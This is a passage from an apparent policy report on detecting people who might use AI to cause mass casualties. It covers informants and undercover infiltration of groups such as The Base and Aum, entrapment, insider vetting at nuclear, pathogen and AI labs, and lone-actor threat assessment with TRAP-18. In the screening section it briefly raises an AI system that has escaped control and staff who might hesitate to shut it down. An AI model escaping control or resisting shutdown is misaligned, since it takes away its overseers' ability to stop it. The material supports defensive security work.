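The founders of RISE exposed themselves by recruiting fourteen more people to reach sixteen. If each recruit had an independent 10 percent chance of going to the police, the chance that at least one would do so was about 77 percent, compared with 19 percent for two recruits. RISE needed so many people because it wanted survivors who would have children. A group that wanted nobody to survive could stay smaller and would be harder to expose in this way.

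The courts did little to punish the founders. Both skipped bail and fled to Cuba, where Schwander went to prison. Pera returned in 1974 and received five years' probation.

### An FBI agent in The Base

The Base was a neo-Nazi network whose members were accelerationists in the sense violent extremists use the word, meaning they hoped to hasten the collapse of society and start a race war. *How I Went Undercover to Expose America's Nazis* (Payne and Shephard, 2025) describes how Payne, an FBI agent, got in. A colleague helped him invent an online persona in one evening. Facebook ignored his racist posts until he added some friends, and then banned him. The ban was useful because neo-Nazis can treat one as a badge of honor.

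Payne first emailed The Base on July 15, 2019. The group replied with questions about his age, race, fitness, military experience and any training in science or engineering. After less than a week of emails, the founder, Rinaldo Nazzaro, invited him to a call with several members. They questioned him for about an hour and invited him to join within a day. Payne got in quickly in part because he had already spent time undercover among bikers and the Ku Klux Klan, and could talk about those experiences from memory.

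The Informant's *Cracking open The Base* reports that the agent joined the Georgia cell in August and stayed until January 12, 2020. He learned that members planned to murder a couple they took for anti-fascists. According to HSToday, the FBI arrested six members of The Base that week, three of them over that plot. Mallin's (2021) *Secret FBI recordings show plotting of terror attacks* describes how the FBI had also spent a month listening to two other members, Patrik Mathews and Brian Lemley, plan an attack at a gun-rights rally in Richmond, Virginia. A judge sentenced each of them to nine years in prison.

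The authorities therefore acted in time on what they learned. But one agent could see only part of the network. According to an FBI affidavit quoted by Good Morning America, cells had a good deal of autonomy, to give everyone else "plausible deniability". Nazzaro, who was living in Russia, was also not among those arrested.

### The anonymous letters about Aum

In the autumn of 1994, Japanese journalists began to see anonymous letters blaming Aum for the sarin attack in Matsumoto. Schreiber reports that the writer seemed to know chemistry and have inside knowledge of Aum, and may have been a former member. Nobody identified the writer. According to Crime Library, police received a message that called Matsumoto "an experiment of sorts" and warned of a massive catastrophe if someone released sarin in a crowded subway, but the message did not lead them to pursue Aum. That account needs some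 caution because it also wrongly says that police arrested Yoshiyuki Kono.

The message may have added little even if the police read it, because they already suspected Aum. They still needed to know where the sarin was and how much Aum had, and they could not ask an anonymous writer. A named insider might have told them before senior officials decided in December that a search would be premature.

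But an insider had good reason to stay anonymous. According to IFLScience, Aum had feared that Shuji Taguchi, the member it murdered in 1989, would talk to the police. Anyone who gave their name also had to trust a police force in which six Aum followers were later found to be serving.

### What suspicion does to a group

Infiltration can deter by denial if plotters know it happens. A founder who thinks the next recruit may be an FBI agent has a reason not to recruit anyone, and a project that needs five specialists may then never start. This can deter someone who does not fear prison, because an informer threatens the project itself.

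The FBI has tried to create such suspicion on purpose. In 1970 an internal memo recommended interviewing more dissenters to spread the idea that there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox". The tactic could probably frighten peaceful protesters more easily than bombers, since the protesters had less practice at secrecy.

It is hard to measure how many plots suspicion has stopped, because people who decide not to recruit anyone leave little evidence. The case of The Base suggests that suspicion has limits as a deterrent. Nazzaro found out that a Canadian journalist had infiltrated the group earlier in 2019, but according to The Informant, he did not know that an FBI agent and an anti-fascist were also inside.

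Groups that suspect spies can also kill their own members. In July 1994 Aum members tortured and murdered Toshio Tomita, a follower they accused of spying. In the late 1980s the Palestinian militant Abu Nidal had hundreds of members of his own organization killed in a hunt for traitors. The purge badly weakened the organization, but police who spread false rumors to provoke another purge would share responsibility for the deaths. A purge can also remove the members with the most doubts, who might have become informants.

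Some plotters may respond by working alone, which leaves the police with less to notice. In figures published by IUPUI, an Indiana university, 52 percent of terrorist incidents planned by four or more people involved at least six preparatory acts, while 54 percent of those planned by one person involved no more than two. Incidents with more preparation were also more likely to fail. An AI model that could replace several specialists would make working alone more practical.

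### How often sources have been decisive

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) covers 86 plots against US targets from 1999 to 2009, 68 of which were foiled. Police or the public noticed the first signs of more than 80 percent of the foiled plots, according to The American Prospect, while intelligence reports supplied the first clue in 19 percent. A summary in Policing with Intelligence (2010) credits tips from the public and informants with stopping about 40 percent. Investigators came across almost one in five while looking into seemingly unrelated crimes.

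*Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (START, 2017), from a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, gives undercover work a larger role. It examines 121 jihadist plots in the United States between 1993 and 2017. The authorities or others wholly or partly foiled 82 percent of them, and most of the foiled plots involved government surveillance or informants who became involved early. Community tips started the investigation in only 13 cases, and tips from families in three.

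These results can both be right. Strom and colleagues looked at the first clue, while START's figure covers surveillance and informants that helped to stop a plot, even if they came in after somebody else's tip. START also counted only jihadist plots, over a period that began six years earlier and ended eight years later. Neither figure measures how often an informant alone was decisive, because the 40 percent includes ordinary members of the public and the 82 percent includes plots stopped in other ways.

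The data may also make the authorities look more effective than they are. A researcher writing for the University of Oslo warns that information about foiled plots often comes from leaks or intelligence officials, and that governments may manipulate it to justify their policies. In *Putting TRAC to Work*, Dahl cites figures showing that only about one in five US cases against people labeled international terrorists led to a conviction in the five years after September 11, and that most of those convicted received no jail time.

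Cases involving biological weapons are closer to the subject but much rarer. Tucker lists seven, but two probably rest on false reports, one of them from a customs informant. In one of the other five cases, recruits exposed RISE. In another, FBI informants penetrated the Minnesota Patriots Council, an antigovernment group that had made the poison ricin. In a third, police arrested a suspect after he talked openly about biological terrorism. The remaining two groups, Aum and the Rajneeshees, a religious group that contaminated salad bars in Oregon in 1984, both carried out attacks. Some Rajneeshees became informants, but only after the group had collapsed. Five cases are too few to give a success rate.

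### Entrapment

An undercover agent who supplies the idea, the weapon and the encouragement may lead someone to attempt a crime they would not otherwise have attempted. The journalist Trevor Aaronson argues in *The Terror Factory* that the FBI has done this repeatedly. He describes defendants who had no contact with terrorist organizations and could not have done serious harm until an informant gave them the means. Such cases would also make informants look more effective in studies of foiled plots, since each counts as a success.

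Some stings begin with a much more determined suspect. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) describes Demetrius Van Crocker, a Tennessee man who wanted sarin and explosives for attacks on government buildings. In 2004 he tried to get them from an undercover FBI agent. Without the agent, Van Crocker might have failed to find a supplier, or he might have found a real one.

US courts allow an entrapment defense when the government induced the crime and the defendant was not already inclined to commit it. In 1992 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a man who had ordered illegal pornography after government agents spent 26 months sending him mailings. The rule protects people who would never have offended, but it applies only after an arrest, and a jury may have little sympathy for someone who agreed to a massacre.

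In an AI case, an agent posing as a seller of computing power could wait for a customer to ask for help with a mass killing. Recordings from the first contact would show who raised the idea. An agent who approached a lonely successionist with a plan, money and a model would have much weaker evidence, because believing that machines should inherit the Earth does not show that someone was already inclined to kill.

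### Watching people for what they believe

Governments have often sent informants among people who were breaking no law. The Rockefeller Commission, a US government inquiry, examined Operation CHAOS, in which the CIA looked for foreign links to American protest movements. To give its agents cover, the operation recruited people from dissident groups or told recruits to join such groups. It did not instruct most of the recruits to report on Americans at home, but it still sent the FBI 3,000 memoranda. Its staff of 52 worked without substantial outside review.

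The FBI ran its own informants among students. In *Surveillance and Subversion of Student Activists, 1967–1970*, Seavey found numerous reports about students in files on antiwar and civil rights activity in St. Louis. The New York Review of Books reported that an FBI campaign against a left-wing professor and his friends in San Diego led to people being terrorized and sometimes shot at.

Japan made the opposite mistake with Aum. A former Tokyo police chief quoted by Fujita said the police had no intelligence about Aum because they were wary of religious groups. The police could have sought informants about the reported crimes without policing anyone's beliefs.

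The US Attorney General tried to draw this line in guidelines issued in 2008. They forbid the FBI to collect information on Americans solely to monitor speech, worship or other constitutionally protected activity. Civil-liberties groups object that the guidelines also let agents use informants in an "assessment", an early inquiry that needs an authorized purpose but no specific evidence of wrongdoing. The FBI replies that it cannot always get such evidence without first asking someone inside the group. That was less true of RISE and Aum, where hospital staff, neighbors and families had all seen something suspicious.

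Agencies also need rules about the crimes their informants commit. A British police inquiry concluded in 2024 that an army agent known as Stakeknife, who had worked in the IRA unit that hunted informers, probably caused more deaths than he prevented. Under a 2021 law, British agencies that authorize an informant to commit a crime must promptly notify an independent judicial commissioner.

Such limits also help the police get tips, because people near a violent group are more likely to report it if they do not expect to be treated as suspects. Policing with Intelligence warns that religious or ideological profiling damages their trust in the police. At a gathering of successionists, an informant would mostly hear opinions that the speakers already publish. If the guests found out about the informant, any who later met a real plotter might not call the FBI.

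### Passing as an AI researcher

Payne could learn enough about a neo-Nazi book to get through an hour's call. An officer posing as a machine-learning researcher would face harder questions, and the group could ask for published papers, code or the names of former colleagues. The FBI could train some officers and hire a few researchers, but not many people have both the technical skill and the temperament to live under a false name. An AI assistant might help an officer answer written questions, though it would be less useful in a long face-to-face technical argument.

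Police would usually find it easier to recruit someone who already had the skills, such as an engineer the group had approached. They could also pose as a landlord, funder or chip supplier, which requires much less expertise. The supplier might learn what equipment the group wanted but not what it planned to do with it, so investigators would still need a technical expert to interpret the order.

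In a group that never meets in person, an officer using an online persona may spend months in the chat room without learning anyone's real name or seeing what a member is running at home. But the members also know little about one another, so the officer has less to fake. The Base, by contrast, brought Payne into its Georgia cell within weeks of a call, and there he learned of the murder plot. If an AI group kept all its contacts online and its plans in private messages between two people, an officer in the main chat might see nothing worse than talk.

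## Insiders with access to dangerous systems, and how they are screened

Ten people who want to modify an open-weight model have to find chips, money and an engineer, and each search might alert someone. An engineer at a frontier AI company already has most of what they need. The company supplies the computing power, the engineer may be able to access unpublished weights, and colleagues are used to seeing the engineer run large experiments.

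The engineer also knows how the company protects itself. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019) quotes an International Atomic Energy Agency warning that insiders can use their authority and knowledge to get around protections, and can choose the weakest target and the best time to act. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Insiders have also sabotaged nuclear plants, though often to send a message rather than to spread radiation. In 1982 Rodney Wilkinson, who was working with the African National Congress, set off explosives on a reactor at South Africa's Koeberg plant before it began operating.

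A violent group can plant a member in an organization or recruit someone who works there. An employee can also approach a group or act alone, and one who acts alone has no group meetings that an informant could attend. A check at hiring may miss insiders who develop a motive later, and Schouten says they are probably more common than those who arrive with one.

Money has been the most common motive for insider crime, but belief can matter more when secrets are involved. A US Defense Department study that Schouten cites found that 74 percent of Americans who began spying in the 1980s did it for money alone. Of those who began between 1990 and 2007, 7 percent did it for money alone, and 57 percent did it because of divided loyalties.

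Insiders, unlike outsiders, can be deterred by the prospect of losing access that took years to earn if an attempt fails. In the model of waiting, this lowers *f* and gives a committed insider a reason to wait until success is likely. An insider who expects to lose access anyway, perhaps because of a transfer or tighter security, has a reason to hurry.

### Reliability checks on nuclear weapons staff

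Since the early 1960s, the US military has run a Personnel Reliability Program for people who work with nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the process. Candidates go through a background investigation, a medical screening and an interview with the official who will certify them. Their unit then keeps evaluating them for as long as they hold the job.

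Commanders can suspend people from nuclear weapons duty temporarily or remove them permanently, and people under stress can take themselves off duty. None of this counts as punishment, which gives people less reason to hide a problem. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022) contains the current rules. They let someone return if the reason for removal no longer exists, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025).

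The military also applies a two-person rule, which forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon. Each person must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong.

Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, published official figures on how many people the program removed. These are some of them:

| Year | People in the program | People removed | Share removed |
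|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3 percent |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0 percent |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6 percent |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9 percent |

Drug abuse accounted for 30 percent of the roughly 66,000 removals between 1975 and 1990, and Abrams thinks drug testing was the main reason the rate fell. Other grounds included alcohol abuse, negligence, criminal convictions and poor attitude. None of the categories was ideological, though one covered contempt for law and authority. The program has since shrunk greatly. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), it covered 10,603 people at the end of 2016, while a separate program covered 36,464 Air Force security staff.

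The removals show that the program often finds drug and alcohol problems, but they don't show how many dangerous people it misses. In the year beginning in January 1989, four men connected with the Bangor submarine base in Washington State killed themselves or other people, and all four had passed the checks. One of them, Shyam Drizpaul, a technician on a missile submarine, shot and killed three people and then himself. His peers knew that he drank heavily, carried an unauthorized handgun and talked about having no problem killing anyone, but this never reached his supervisors.

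Another, an 18-year-old Marine, shot himself on guard duty. He had talked about suicide, but fellow servicemen did not report it because he was always "joking around". A Pentagon official told GAO that supervisors rarely learned of problems through reports from peers. The Defense Department then drafted a rule that required people to report concerns and warned that staying silent might cast doubt on their own reliability.

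### Pathogen laboratories and Bruce Ivins

Anyone in the United States who wants to work with the most dangerous pathogens must first pass a government security check. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates this work, had 8,902 active security assessments and denied access to 18 people. Federal law allows the government to refuse people it reasonably suspects of terrorist crimes or of knowing involvement with a terrorist organization. Someone with a clean record who privately hoped for human extinction would probably pass.

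In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to addresses in New York and Washington. Five people died and at least 17 fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland, had mailed the spores and acted alone. He died of an apparently deliberate overdose in July 2008, after learning that prosecutors planned to charge him, so no court tried the case.

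A federal judge later authorized a panel of nine, most of them psychiatrists, to examine Ivins's medical records. CBS News' *Panel* reports that they found he already had a long psychiatric history when the laboratory hired him in 1980, and that he left it off his annual medical forms. He gave investigators the name of a psychiatrist who had seen a dangerous side of him, but they never interviewed her or read her records, though he had signed waivers allowing it.

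Panel member Schouten gave further details in a talk reported by NTI, a nuclear security organization. On clearance forms, Ivins wrote question marks beside questions about depression and multiple personality disorder, and nobody followed up. Officials did not read letters from his therapists because of their "length and illegibility". In his last months at work, colleagues saw him with a black eye from a drunken fall and did not report it. According to Lawfare, the panel also concluded that only his involuntary commitment to psychiatric care had prevented a mass shooting.

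The panel thought his history should have disqualified him from holding a clearance, and therefore from having access to anthrax. Yet the Army granted him a new clearance in 2004, three years after the attacks, and did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009.

The scientific evidence against Ivins is weaker than the FBI suggested. Investigators traced the spores to a flask at his laboratory, partly by comparing genetic mutations. A National Research Council committee found the similarities consistent with that conclusion but said the FBI had not definitively explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising independently. The committee could not identify the source from the science alone, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). Its chair told reporters that the evidence was "not as definitive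 as stated", according to the Associated Press (2011). The committee took no position on Ivins's guilt, and the FBI said its case also rested on traditional detective work.

The criticisms of the vetting hold even if Ivins was innocent, because investigators ignored warnings from him and his therapists. But better vetting would have prevented the attacks only if he was guilty. The panel also had the advantage of knowing whose file to read. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) reports that the panel's members did not try to profile a bioterrorist and that none of them believes such a profile exists.

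Nobody has established a motive either. Schouten suggests that Ivins may have wanted to restore his standing at work, draw attention to the danger of biological attacks, or profit from a vaccine patent he partly owned. A test for extreme beliefs would probably have missed him.

After the case, a federal working group recommended more frequent security screening, random drug tests and closer health monitoring, according to Rutgers NJMS. In *Lessons not learned*, Culp argues that microbiologists should face the same scrutiny as nuclear weapons scientists. But most people with a mental illness are no danger to anyone, and scientists may avoid treatment if they expect to lose their jobs for seeking it.

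### What AI companies do

In May 2025 Anthropic began requiring two people to authorize access to the weights of its most capable models. It also revised its safety policy that month so that the security standard for those models did not require protection against sophisticated insiders. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its vetting of staff and limited who could discuss sensitive projects.

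Governments have mostly let AI companies decide how to screen insiders. The European Union's 2025 code of practice, which AI developers can choose to sign, calls for background checks on people who could gain access to unreleased model weights. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they protect those weights from people inside and outside the company. The US government, in its AI Action Plan, told agencies to help developers guard against insider threats. None of these measures requires the medical reviews and continuing evaluation that nuclear weapons staff undergo.

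The most detailed public guide to how much further companies could go comes from Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study. It covers techniques for building better models, and extends an earlier RAND framework for protecting weights. Each of its five levels adds to the measures below it. Level 1 consists mostly of basic computer security, and the others include these measures for staff:

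| Level | Whom it should stop | Added measures for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Most opportunistic professional hackers | Security training, sharing research only with teams that need it, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Disgruntled employees and criminal syndicates | Screening of new hires, software that looks for unusual behavior, spot checks |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Two people for access to the most sensitive work, travel limits, reporting of relationships, compulsory vacations |
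| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Government-cleared staff, no one working in more than one compartment |

Compulsory vacations can expose hidden activity that stops without its usual operator. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each level would require but do not recommend one for every company. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, estimates that frontier companies are roughly at level 3 of RAND's scale. It also reports that in April 2026 an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor. Insider programs therefore have to cover contractors too.

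Techniques are harder to guard than weights. A company can keep weights on a few servers and limit how much data leaves them, but an employee can give away a valuable technique in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main defense is therefore to divide the company's secrets into *compartments*, so that each person learns only some of them and even a planted spy can't steal them all. Compartments would do less to stop someone who needed only one secret, or who wanted to sabotage a system they already worked on.

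### The base-rate problem

Suppose an AI company has 5,000 staff, two of whom would use their access to cause a catastrophe. The company has a test that flags 80 percent of dangerous people (its *sensitivity*) and clears 95 percent of harmless people (its *specificity*).

On average, the test flags 1.6 of the two dangerous people. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 4,998, which is about 250 people. The share of flagged people who are dangerous is therefore

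1.6 / (1.6 + 249.9) ≈ 0.6 percent.

More than 99 percent of the people flagged are innocent. If the test's errors are independent, it also has a 36 percent chance of missing at least one of the two dangerous people.

The result is poor because dangerous people are so rare. The test would need a specificity of about 99.97 percent for half of the people it flags to be dangerous. A second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, would cut the list to about 12 or 13 innocent people and 1.3 dangerous ones, so about 9 percent of those left would be dangerous. In practice, the two tests would probably rely on some of the same warning signs and make the same mistakes.

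The 80 percent figure is also generous. Nobody knows how well a test would identify employees who want to end humanity, because there are no known cases to try it on. Schouten writes that tools for profiling malicious insiders through their language or behavior are still unproven.

Research on ordinary sabotage is less encouraging than it can seem. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, which found that 97 percent had worried supervisors or coworkers beforehand. That figure is similar to a test's sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects. To judge how much a worried coworker's report should raise suspicion, the company would also need to know how many harmless employees worry their colleagues, which can't be learned from a study of saboteurs alone.

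Given these numbers, the company couldn't justify firing people because of a flag, but it could still talk to them or briefly pause their access to model weights. The nuclear program removed as many as 5 percent of its people in a year, about the share this test would flag. This was possible partly because removal was not a punishment and the military had other work for them. If an AI company treated every flag as an accusation, it would soon have 250 aggrieved employees, some of whom would still know a lot about its security.

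### Screening for belief

No study has tested whether successionists are more likely than other people to act harmfully, and the case for keeping them away from a company's most powerful systems depends first on that.

The best argument for asking about beliefs is that a committed insider may give no other warning. A person can have a clean record, no debts and excellent reviews, and still want the catastrophe their job is meant to prevent. This matters most for someone responsible for shutting down an AI system that has escaped control, who might hesitate to do it if they thought an AI takeover would be good.

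The assassination of India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, shows the danger of ignoring divided loyalties. In June 1984 she sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, Sikhism's holiest site. Officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound, but she refused because that would have contradicted her claim to be secular. Two of the bodyguards murdered her on October 31.

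Reassigning all of Indira Gandhi's Sikh guards would probably have saved her life, but it would also have treated every loyal Sikh guard as a suspect. Her killers had a specific, recent grievance against her, whereas a successionist at an AI company usually has no such grievance and may want the technology to succeed as much as the employer does.

Two American cases also seem to support screening for belief. Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, defended Osama bin Laden and justified suicide bombing in front of colleagues for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look discriminatory. Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear plants and was later arrested in Yemen over alleged links to al-Qaeda. He had told fellow union members "if a holy war comes, look out", and apparently none of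 them reported it.

But both men did more than hold an unusual opinion. Hasan endorsed killing and wrote to a man his own government considered a terrorist, and Mobley made what sounded like a threat. An employer could act on this conduct without asking about religion. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider risk from AI, likewise defines a human insider as someone who "betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways".

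Suppose that 500 of the company's 5,000 staff are successionists, and that both dangerous people are among them. A successionist would then be ten times as likely to be dangerous as the average employee, but the chance would be only 0.4 percent. Excluding all successionists would remove 498 harmless people along with the two dangerous ones. If the two dangerous people were not successionists and instead wanted money or revenge, the same policy would remove 500 harmless people and leave both dangerous people in place.

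These figures are also reliable only if people answer honestly. If the company excluded successionists, it could easily find the harmless ones who had published essays, but a dangerous one would have a strong reason to lie. Others would stop discussing the subject at work, and colleagues might then not notice when someone began planning to act on the belief. Exclusion could also create the grievances that lead to sabotage. In the study of computer saboteurs, 92 percent of the attacks followed a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute.

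The law limits how employers can screen people, though the rules differ between countries. US federal law forbids most employers from discriminating by religion, which can include a moral conviction held as strongly as a religious one. It generally doesn't protect political opinions in private companies. California, where several leading AI companies are based, also forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, so a successionist who campaigned against AI regulation might have a legal claim there.

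British law protects philosophical beliefs if they are serious, sincerely held and compatible with human dignity. In 2009 an appeal tribunal ruled that a belief in man-made climate change could qualify. The hope that machines will replace humans might qualify too, but the belief that everyone should be killed almost certainly would not.

Employers have more freedom when a job requires a US security clearance, because courts rarely overturn a refusal to grant one. Even so, the official guidelines on allegiance focus on conduct such as supporting or advocating sabotage and terrorism. AI companies could use a similar standard and screen people for whether they will do the job, whatever they think about the distant future. They could ask everyone in a critical job whether they would carry out an order to shut a system down, test them in drills, and reassign anyone who refused.

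### Limiting what one person can do

A company can also protect itself by limiting access, which doesn't require knowing who is dangerous. Suppose only 100 of the 5,000 employees can reach the weights. If the two dangerous people are no more likely than anyone else to be in that group, there is about a 4 percent chance that at least one of them is. The real chance would be higher, because a committed insider would probably seek out one of those jobs. But the company could examine 100 people carefully, and the same test would wrongly flag only about five of them.

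Requiring two people for any dangerous action works against insiders motivated by greed, anger or ideology. It can also stop a loyal employee from acting under threat, unless criminals threaten both people. In Belfast in 2004, two managers had to open the Northern Bank's vault together, so thieves took both men's families hostage and stole £26 million.

In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, several insiders worked together in about 10 percent of the crimes. A company with a two-person rule could make this harder by choosing the second person from another team and not letting employees pick their own partner. The second person also has to understand the work, because an engineer who approves a change to a model's code without understanding it can't tell whether it is harmful.

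Insiders can learn which controls people ignore. At one Russian nuclear institute, staff leaving the vault passed through two radiation detectors. Work in the next building set off the more sensitive one on Thursdays, so staff switched it off, and an insider planning a theft would have known to choose a Thursday. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his name to find out whether anyone was investigating him. The people who run a company's monitoring therefore need monitoring too, by someone whose records they can't see.

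All these controls have drawbacks. Strict compartments would slow down researchers, who learn from one another. Compartments can also hide a dangerous person, because each colleague may see only one warning sign. Two FBI-led offices had access to some of Hasan's emails, and each thought the other was watching him. A company that divides its secrets therefore needs one place where employees can report worries about a colleague without revealing what they are working on.

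Safeguards can fail if a company makes exceptions to them. A chief executive racing to release a model may be tempted to let a trusted engineer skip the second approval, and would judge the risk poorly if both of them hoped AI would replace humanity. A company can guard against this by building the approval requirement into its systems so that no one can waive it alone.

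## Lone actors and the warning signs they give

Informants and employers' checks can miss a person who works alone at home with an open-weight model. But many people who plan violence alone tell someone about it, or change in ways that family, friends or colleagues notice.

Behavioral threat assessment uses these signs to judge whether a person is moving towards violence. A team that includes police and mental-health professionals usually makes the assessment, based on what the person says and does. The team does not rely on a demographic profile or treat an extreme belief as enough evidence by itself.

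One reason to avoid profiles is that nobody has found a reliable one. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020) describes a psychiatrist's reports on 29 Islamist terrorists, which revealed no single type. It also cites a comparison that found far more similarities than differences between right-wing lone attackers and those with other ideologies, including in the warning signs they gave. The same signs may therefore be useful in assessing someone with a rarer motive, such as a wish for human extinction.

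Beliefs are a poor guide to who will take part in violence. *Beyond binary* points out that even people who support terrorism may be unwilling or unable to do so. A successionist who has never endorsed violence is even less of a concern.

The team also doesn't have to predict who will attack. It can try to lower the risk anyway, just as doctors treat high blood pressure without knowing which patients would otherwise have a stroke.

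### What a team looks for

These are four of the main warning signs, with invented examples from AI:

| Sign | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Telling a third party of an intent to harm a target | An engineer tells a friend that he plans to kill the staff of a safety institute |
| Fixation | A growing, unhealthy preoccupation with a person or cause, while work and relationships suffer | He stops working and talks only about humanity's replacement |
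| Last-resort language | Signs that the person thinks violence is the only option and must happen soon | He writes that after next month's vote on an AI ban it will be too late |
| Pathway behavior | Researching, planning or preparing an attack | He studies the institute's entrances and buys a weapon |

The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, is a checklist developed by the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy to help trained professionals decide which cases are urgent. Eight of its 18 items are warning behaviors, which tend to appear close to an attack. Four of these are in the table. The other four are seeing oneself as a warrior or agent of a cause, a first act of violence unrelated to the target, a burst of activity, and a direct threat to the target or police. The remaining ten items mostly describe a person's history and circumstances, such as a grievance, a career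 setback or an ideology that justifies violence.

The assessor marks each item as present or absent, but there is no cutoff score. If only items from the second group are present, the team monitors the case. If even one warning behavior is present, the team should act, for example by interviewing the person, talking to relatives, checking records and making a safety plan. Guldimann and Meloy add that a team should probably also act if someone combines a grievance, a justifying ideology and increasingly rigid thinking, even without a warning behavior.

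Lone attackers seldom threaten their targets directly. A threat always deserves attention, but the lack of one doesn't mean that a person is safe.

### How often lone attackers give warning

Gill, Horgan and Deckert examined 119 people who had carried out or planned lone-actor terrorism. In 79 percent of cases, other people knew about the person's extremist ideology. In 64 percent, family or friends knew of a specific intent to engage in terrorism, and in 58 percent, somebody knew about research, planning or preparation.

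The FBI's study of 52 lone offenders in the United States, who together killed 258 people in attacks between 1972 and 2015, gives a lower figure. HSToday reports that someone else knew about the planning or preparation in only a quarter of the cases, although the vast majority of the attackers left some trail, such as aggressive behavior, writings or videos. According to Security Magazine, the FBI found that the attackers were rarely completely isolated. It concluded that nobody can predict this kind of terrorism, but that bystanders who recognize and report worrying behavior may help prevent it.

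One likely reason for the gap between 58 percent and a quarter is that Gill, Horgan and Deckert included people who only planned attacks. Police are more likely to stop a plot that somebody knows about, so a sample with failed plots should contain more leakage. The studies also used different records.

The measured rate of leakage depends heavily on the records available. Brugh, Desmarais and Simons-Rudolph applied TRAP-18 to lone jihadists using only public information, and found leakage in 35 percent of the American cases and 13 percent of the European ones. In the average case, they could not tell whether nine of the 18 items were present. Nine of the Americans but one of the Europeans had been caught in sting operations, in which agents record what a suspect says. The true rate of leakage is therefore uncertain, but all these studies found enough of it to make listening worthwhile.

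### Telling attackers from everyone else

A warning sign is much less useful if many harmless people show it too. For Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *The Base Rate Study*, the question was how common such signs are among ordinary people. They surveyed 2,108 adults in Britain, the United States and Western Europe, and asked 706 of them directly about sensitive matters. Of those 706:

- 12.8 percent had expressed a desire to hurt others
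- 19.6 percent had engaged with an extremist group's propaganda
- 7.1 percent had searched online for extremist material
- 3.3 percent had access to a stockpile of weapons

The participants came from a paid online panel, so they may not represent the public. Still, treating one adult in eight as a likely terrorist would be absurd. Some supposed risk factors, such as financial problems and being disrespected, were more common among the participants than among 125 lone-actor terrorists. That may be partly because news reports and court records, the main sources on the terrorists, often leave out everyday troubles.

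In a study of 111 lone-actor terrorists that Guldimann and Meloy describe, leakage, fixation, pathway behavior and identification with a cause each appeared in at least 77 percent of cases. But *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a paper that Meloy co-wrote, lists pathway behavior, identification, a burst of activity and last-resort language as the four behaviors that have separated attackers from non-attackers in several studies. Leakage and fixation are not on that list. Presumably, many people who never attack anyone also become obsessed with a cause and talk about violence. Leakage is a good reason to look into a case, but pathway behavior such as buying a weapon is stronger evidence that an attack is coming.

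Tests of the whole TRAP-18 checklist have had promising but limited results. Challacombe and Lucas applied it to 58 cases involving sovereign citizens, an American antigovernment movement, and it correctly classified 76 percent of them as violent or nonviolent. Calling every case violent would have been right 52 percent of the time. In Germany, Böckler and colleagues studied 80 people convicted of Islamist offenses, 20 of whom had attempted or carried out serious attacks. The checklist identified 16 of the 20 and wrongly flagged about four of the other 60. Because everyone in the German sample had already committed a crime, the study couldn't measure how many false alarms the checklist would raise among people who had not.

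*Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) combined four tests of TRAP-18 and found a correlation of 0.62 between its scores and violence, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The four results varied widely, from 0.21 to 0.82. Established tools for predicting other crimes reach only about 0.3 to 0.5. The reviewers suspect that the high figure for TRAP-18 partly reflects small samples and hindsight, because the researchers already knew who had attacked when they filled in the checklist.

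None of the studies in the review, which covers research up to the end of 2021, assessed people first and then tracked what they did. Meloy co-wrote most of the studies of TRAP-18 and may receive royalties from it. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues conclude that such tools are useful checklists but should never be the only basis for an important security decision.

Detection also works worst on quiet people. Among the 111 terrorists, investigators or researchers found pathway behavior in 93 percent of the thwarted cases but only 72 percent of the successful ones. Successful attackers also depended less on online communities, where somebody might have noticed their posts.

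### The Palm Springs bombing

On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs and set it off. The explosion killed him, injured several other people and destroyed the building. The clinic was closed at the time, and no embryos were damaged, according to *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025).

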